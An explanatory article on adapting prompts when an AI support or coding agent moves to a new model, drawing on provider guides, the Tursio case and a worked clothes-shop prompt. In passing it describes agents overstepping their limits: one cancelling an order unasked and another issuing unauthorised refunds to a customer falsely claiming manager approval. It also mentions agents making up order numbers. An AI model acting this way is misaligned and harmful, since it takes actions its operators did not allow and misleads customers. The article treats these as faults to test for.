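A rewrite starts with what the model can't infer: the shop's policies, the actions the agent may take and the format that other software expects. Someone then runs the test cases, reads the failures, adds a line for each recurring one and reruns the cases. It's hard to predict how many rounds this will take. The team ends up knowing why every line is there, which makes the next upgrade easier, but the prompt has no protection against failures that the test cases don't trigger.

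An easy way to choose is to run the old prompt and a bare one on the same cases. If the bare prompt scores almost as high, a rewrite looks promising. If it scores much lower, the old lines still help, and trimming is safer than rewriting. A team whose old model retires in two weeks should probably port the prompt now and trim it later.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic recommend

OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.5* recommends a rewrite. It advises developers to treat GPT-5.5 as "a new model family to tune for", start fresh with "the smallest prompt that preserves the product contract", and then adjust the reasoning effort, tool descriptions and output format against representative examples. OpenAI doesn't define "product contract", but its suggested prompt outline has sections for the goal, success criteria, constraints, output and stopping rules.

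OpenAI recommends moving output format definitions out of the prompt and into Structured Outputs, an API feature that validates the reply. It also recommends dropping the current date, because GPT-5.5 already has the date in UTC. A British shop might still need to give the local date. Between midnight and 1 a.m. in summer, the date in Britain is a day ahead of UTC, and a return window may just have closed.

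Anthropic says that Opus 5 performs well on existing Opus 4.8 prompts, which favours porting. The two companies disagree less than they seem to, because Anthropic is saying that the old prompt will work, while OpenAI is explaining how to get the best results. Anthropic also cut most of Claude Code's own prompt for Opus 5, so it evidently thinks that even a working prompt can be worth trimming.

The size of the upgrade matters too. In its Sonnet 5.5 checklist, Anthropic includes "Review your prompts" only for teams coming from Sonnet 4 or earlier, although it tells everyone to re-evaluate model-specific instructions. OpenAI doesn't publish scores comparing ported and fresh prompts on GPT-5.5, so a team can't tell in advance how much a fresh prompt would help.

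### Tursio's move to GPT-4.1

In *Prompt Migration* (2025), Tripathi, Nema and colleagues describe how their company, Tursio, rewrote its prompts. Tursio sells search software that turns plain-English questions into database operations such as filtering and sorting. It built the software on GPT-4-32k in 2023 and moved to GPT-4.5-preview when OpenAI scheduled the older model's shutdown. OpenAI soon deprecated GPT-4.5-preview too, with three months' notice, and Tursio moved to GPT-4.1.

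With the old prompts, GPT-4-32k passed all of Tursio's tests, GPT-4.1 passed 98% and GPT-4.5-preview passed 97.3%. Some of this drop was inevitable, because Tursio had stabilised its prompts on GPT-4-32k until every test passed, and no other model could score higher.

Both newer models invented column names, made sorting and grouping mistakes, and treated a column called `TIMES_LATE` as a time. GPT-4.1 also inferred less than its predecessor. When asked for figures "over time", it left out the instruction to sort them. GPT-4.5-preview had the same problems and sometimes replied with messages such as "could not find", which Tursio's program couldn't read.

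The old prompt for finding filters, in simplified form, told the model to extract them and to write column names with underscores and without quotes. It then gave some examples. The new prompt specified the exact output format and told the model to infer columns that the question only implied. It also told the model to keep filter values close to the user's words and to return an empty list if there were no filters. With the new prompts, GPT-4.1 passed every test.

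The rewrite lengthened Tursio's prompts from a few lines to a page. OpenAI now expects prompts for GPT-5.5 to be shorter, but the added lines mostly describe the required result, which OpenAI still wants in a prompt, and include few of the steps for reaching it.

Tursio also built a separate testbed of 110 questions drawn from hundreds of production workloads. The easy questions name their operations openly, as in "Show top 3 city by lineitem count before Dec 2003". The moderate ones reword the easy ones, and the hard ones leave some operations implicit. Tursio's procedure has five steps:

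1. Run the testbed on the new model.
2. Update the prompts for the tasks that fail.
3. Use the provider's prompting guide as a reference for the changes.
4. Repeat until every question passes.
5. Run the older regression tests. If any fail, extend the testbed and start again.

Tursio's first migration took a couple of months, and the company says this procedure reduces the time to a couple of weeks.

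Tripathi and colleagues don't report how many regression tests they had or how often they repeated them. Rewriting until all 110 questions pass can also fit the prompt to those questions, and they report no score on any others. Tursio didn't compare the page-long prompts with a few targeted patches, so patches might have worked just as well.

### Letting a model adapt the prompt

Tripathi and colleagues suggest that a model could do the rewriting, given the failed prompt and the provider's guide, but they leave this for future work. An earlier method, from Li, Aggarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from Contrastive Prompts*, adapts a prompt by using negative flips:

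1. Run the old and new models on 50 training examples and collect those that only the old model gets right.
2. Pick three of these at random, have a model explain the failures, and write a candidate prompt from the reasons they share.
3. Do this ten times to get ten candidates.
4. Score the candidates, along with prompts from earlier rounds, on the training examples.
5. Show a model the three best and three worst prompts, and have it write a new one that follows the pattern of the best.

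The method repeats these steps for up to 50 rounds. Using three failures at a time keeps the prompt from becoming too specific to one example. Scoring on all the training examples helps catch prompts that repair the flips but break cases the new model already gets right.

Li and colleagues tested a move from Claude 3 Haiku to Claude 3 Sonnet on 17 multiple-choice tasks. They compared three kinds of prompt on Sonnet: one optimised for Haiku and left unchanged, an adapted version of it, and one optimised for Sonnet from scratch. The table shows the share of head-to-head comparisons each kind won, using the version that scored best in training.

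| Type of task | Unchanged | Adapted | From scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic and arithmetic (10 tasks) | 40% | 50% | 65% |
| Language understanding (4 tasks) | 50% | 100% | 0% |
| World knowledge (3 tasks) | 83% | 67% | 0% |

No approach was best for every type of task, and the unchanged prompt won most often on world knowledge. With so few tasks, the results are unstable. When the researchers used the prompt from the last round instead, the adapted prompt's share on world knowledge fell from 67% to 17%. The figures don't show how large the wins were. The test also wasn't a true upgrade, because Haiku and Sonnet are a small and a larger model from the same generation.

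The shop would also have to include tool calls, pauses and costs in the score, or the method could select a prompt that makes the agent run a search every time a user says "hi".

### Migration by coding agents

OpenAI and Anthropic both provide commands that have a coding agent do part of the migration. In Codex, a developer can type `$openai-docs migrate this project to the GPT-6 model family`. OpenAI says Codex will then apply the changes its GPT-6 guide recommends. These include changing the model name, moving tool calls to OpenAI's newer Responses API and removing settings such as `temperature` when the model runs with reasoning on. The guide recommends keeping the current reasoning effort where the new model supports it.

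The guide also contains sample prompt text, which OpenAI tells developers to evaluate on their own work. One sample is an instruction not to introduce "approval flows" because of hypothetical risks. That instruction might suit a coding agent but would be a bad one for an agent that issues refunds, so a developer should read every prompt change before accepting it.

Anthropic's equivalent in Claude Code is `/claude-api migrate this project to claude-sonnet-5-5`. Its guide covers settings that now cause errors and some changes that don't. For example, longer notes that Sonnet 5.5 writes between tool calls arrive in a different part of the response, which is empty by default, so an interface that used to display them stops doing so. Anthropic leaves developers to compare effort levels again. They also have to recalculate costs, because the same text takes about 30% more tokens on Sonnet 5.5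 than on Sonnet 4.6.

The `/doctor` command in Claude Code works on skills and CLAUDE.md files instead of API code. Anthropic says the command will "rightsize" them using lessons the company learned from cutting its own prompt. Those lessons include leaving out facts obvious from the project's files and splitting long skills into parts that the model loads when it needs them.

Developers still have to test the results of all three commands. A coding agent can find an unsupported `temperature` setting because the guide lists it. But if a prompt includes the rule "Never promise a delivery date", the agent can't tell from those words that the shop once had to compensate a bride whose dress arrived after her wedding.

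### The delete-and-restore routine

A more drastic approach is to delete all the old instructions and see what the new model does. People usually attribute this to Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code. The AI Corner's *Anthropic Deleted 80% of Claude Code's Prompt. It Got Smarter* lists five steps: delete the full prompt, run the product without it, watch for failures, add back only the lines that fix them, and repeat at every model release.

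That list is the newsletter's paraphrase of an interview Cherny gave in July 2026 at Y Combinator, a startup investor. A quotation posted on Hacker News partly supports it. In the quotation, the interviewer suggests that Cherny's team deletes the codebase and the prompt at every release, and Cherny agrees, except that "we don't delete the entire codebase".

His direct advice was for a narrower group, people who use Claude Code but "aren't building agentic products." In *Delete your CLAUDE.md*, Hills quotes him telling them to delete their CLAUDE.md, skills and hooks (actions that Claude Code triggers automatically) every six months.

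The routine dates back at least to a February 2026 interview, recorded in an unofficial transcript, Versolexis' *Inside Claude Code with its creator Boris Cherny*. The interviewer asked what to do when a CLAUDE.md file grows to thousands of tokens. Cherny recommended deleting it and starting fresh, then adding instructions back "a little bit at a time" when the model goes off track. He expected people to need fewer instructions with each new model.

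Cherny's personal file had only two lines, both about submitting code for review. But his team's shared file had a couple of thousand tokens, and colleagues still added corrections to it several times a week, even though he recommended starting over when the file got too long.

The routine suits a programmer who watches the agent work and can undo its mistakes. The shop's agent answers customers directly, and they may not notice a wrong return deadline until it has passed. The shop could still delete the whole prompt in a test environment, where a bad answer harms nobody.

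Even there, a short test can make a useful line look unnecessary. A commenter on Hacker News still had to remind Codex to fetch large numbers of database records in batches. Fetching everything at once can work on a small database, so a developer who tested the agent on one would see no reason to keep the reminder.

### Keeping a reason and a test for each line

Rare, costly failures are the strongest argument against deleting lines first and restoring them later. Suppose that without a certain line, the shop's agent would issue an unauthorised refund once in 5,000 conversations. A test of 300 conversations would have a 94% chance of missing this failure, so the line would probably look useless. If the agent handles 20,000 conversations a week, deleting the line would lead to about four unauthorised refunds weekly, which would cost £800 at £200 each.

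Keeping the line is cheap by comparison. If it is 40 tokens long and the agent makes five model calls per conversation, the shop pays for 4 million extra tokens a week, which comes to £8 at an invented price of £2 per million. This figure excludes any harm the line does to other conversations, which the shop would have to measure separately.

Anthropic's *Give Claude context* recommends adding a line to CLAUDE.md when Claude gets something wrong twice, and deleting outdated lines every quarter. That makes sense for naming conventions, but a shop that waited for a second unauthorised refund before adding a rule would lose money on both refunds. Anthropic partly allows for such cases by advising developers not to overconstrain skills "except in highly important areas".

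The shop can delete lines more safely if it records why each one exists and keeps a test case for it. The record should include what went wrong, which model did it and a transcript of the failure. It can sit in a code comment beside the prompt, where the model doesn't have to read it. Claude Code's developers do something similar. In a study of its source code, zhanghandong found comments labelled `@[MODEL LAUNCH]`. When a new model is ready, engineers can search for that label to find everything that needs updating.

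For the refund line, the test case could be the conversation with the angry customer who claims to have a manager's approval. The shop first runs it 40 times on the old model without the line. If the old model never issues the refund, the case doesn't reproduce the problem, and a pass on the new model would be little evidence that it can do without the line.

Suppose the old model issues the refund in 14 of the 40 runs. If the new model issues it even once without the line, it still has the fault, and the line should stay. If it never does, the true rate for this conversation could still be as high as about 7%. That is a big improvement on the old model's 35%, but probably not enough to justify removing the line to save £8 a week.

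If nobody recorded why an older line was added, the version history or support tickets may explain it. If they don't, the shop can consider what would happen if the model did the opposite of what the line says. It can delete a line about greetings and wait for complaints, but it should keep a line about money, safety or the law until someone has written a test for it.

Keeping a line doesn't guarantee that the model will follow it. Another Hacker News commenter had put the rule about batches in AGENTS.md and complained that Codex and Claude ignored or forgot half the file within a minute or so. Code that limits the size of a database query would work better, whichever model the team uses.

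### One prompt through an upgrade

The shop's old prompt has eight lines:

```text
1. You are the support agent for an online clothes shop.
2. CRITICAL: You MUST search the knowledge base.
3. Double-check your answer before replying.
4. Be concise.
5. When a customer asks about an order, you must call the order lookup.
6. Swimwear is non-returnable.
7. Never refund more than £100 without a manager's approval.
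8. Always ask before taking any action.
```

The new model and its test results are invented, but its faults resemble ones that providers and developers have reported. The shop first runs the old prompt unchanged, then changes one line at a time and reruns the cases after each change.

The shop softens **line 2** because the agent searches when customers say "thanks". It removes the capitals and limits the rule to questions about returns, shipping or refunds. The needless searches mostly stop, but the agent now answers a question about gift wrapping without searching, because gift wrapping isn't on the list. The shop then adds "or any other shop policy" to the line.

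**Line 3 was deleted.** Without it, the new model gets 431 of the 500 cases right, compared with 430 with it, and the median reply takes six seconds instead of nine. The line was meant to prevent wrong answers, which the shop's cases can detect, so these results are good evidence that the agent no longer needs it.

**Line 4** now lists explicitly what every reply about a policy must include, because replies have become so short that some leave out the return deadline.

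When a customer asks "where's my parcel?" without giving an order number, the agent sometimes makes one up. Line 5 now explicitly tells it to ask for the number.

**Lines 1 and 6 were kept.** Line 1 states the model's job, and line 6 states a fact about the shop that no model could infer.

**The shop keeps line 7 word for word.** In 300 ordinary conversations, the agent issues no unauthorised refunds with or without this line. In the angry-customer test, it issues two in 40 runs without the line and none with it. "Never" is right here because the rule has no exceptions. The shop also adds the £100 limit to the refund tool's code.

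Someone added **line 8** after the old model cancelled an order when the customer had only asked whether cancelling was possible. The new model follows the line so closely that it asks permission to look up a tracking number. The replacement explicitly separates harmless actions from ones that need confirmation.

Anthropic made a similar change to Claude Code's prompt for Sonnet 4.5. *Claude Code 2.0 System Prompt Changes* shows that the old text told the model to join multiple commands with ";" or "&&" and "DO NOT use newlines". The new text tells it to run independent commands in parallel, use "&&" when one command depends on another, and use ";" only when an earlier failure doesn't matter.

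The shop's new prompt reads:

```text
You are the support agent for an online clothes shop.
Search the knowledge base before answering questions about returns,
shipping, refunds or any other shop policy, because our policies differ
from other shops'. Greetings and thanks need no search.
Keep replies short. When you explain a policy, include the decision, any
deadline and what the customer should do next.
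Look up an order before answering questions about it. If the order number
is missing, ask for it.
Swimwear is non-returnable.
Never refund more than £100 without a manager's approval.
Look up orders and policies without asking. Before cancelling an order,
changing an address or issuing a refund, confirm it with the customer.
```

The new prompt has one fewer instruction than the old one but about twice as many words. Most of the added words state conditions and exceptions that the old model inferred or ignored. The shop then compares the whole new prompt with the original on cases it hasn't used yet, since five changes that each passed alone could still interfere with one another.

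The shop also keeps the record and test case for line 3 because a later model may need the line again, as happened with Anthropic's ban on "genuinely".
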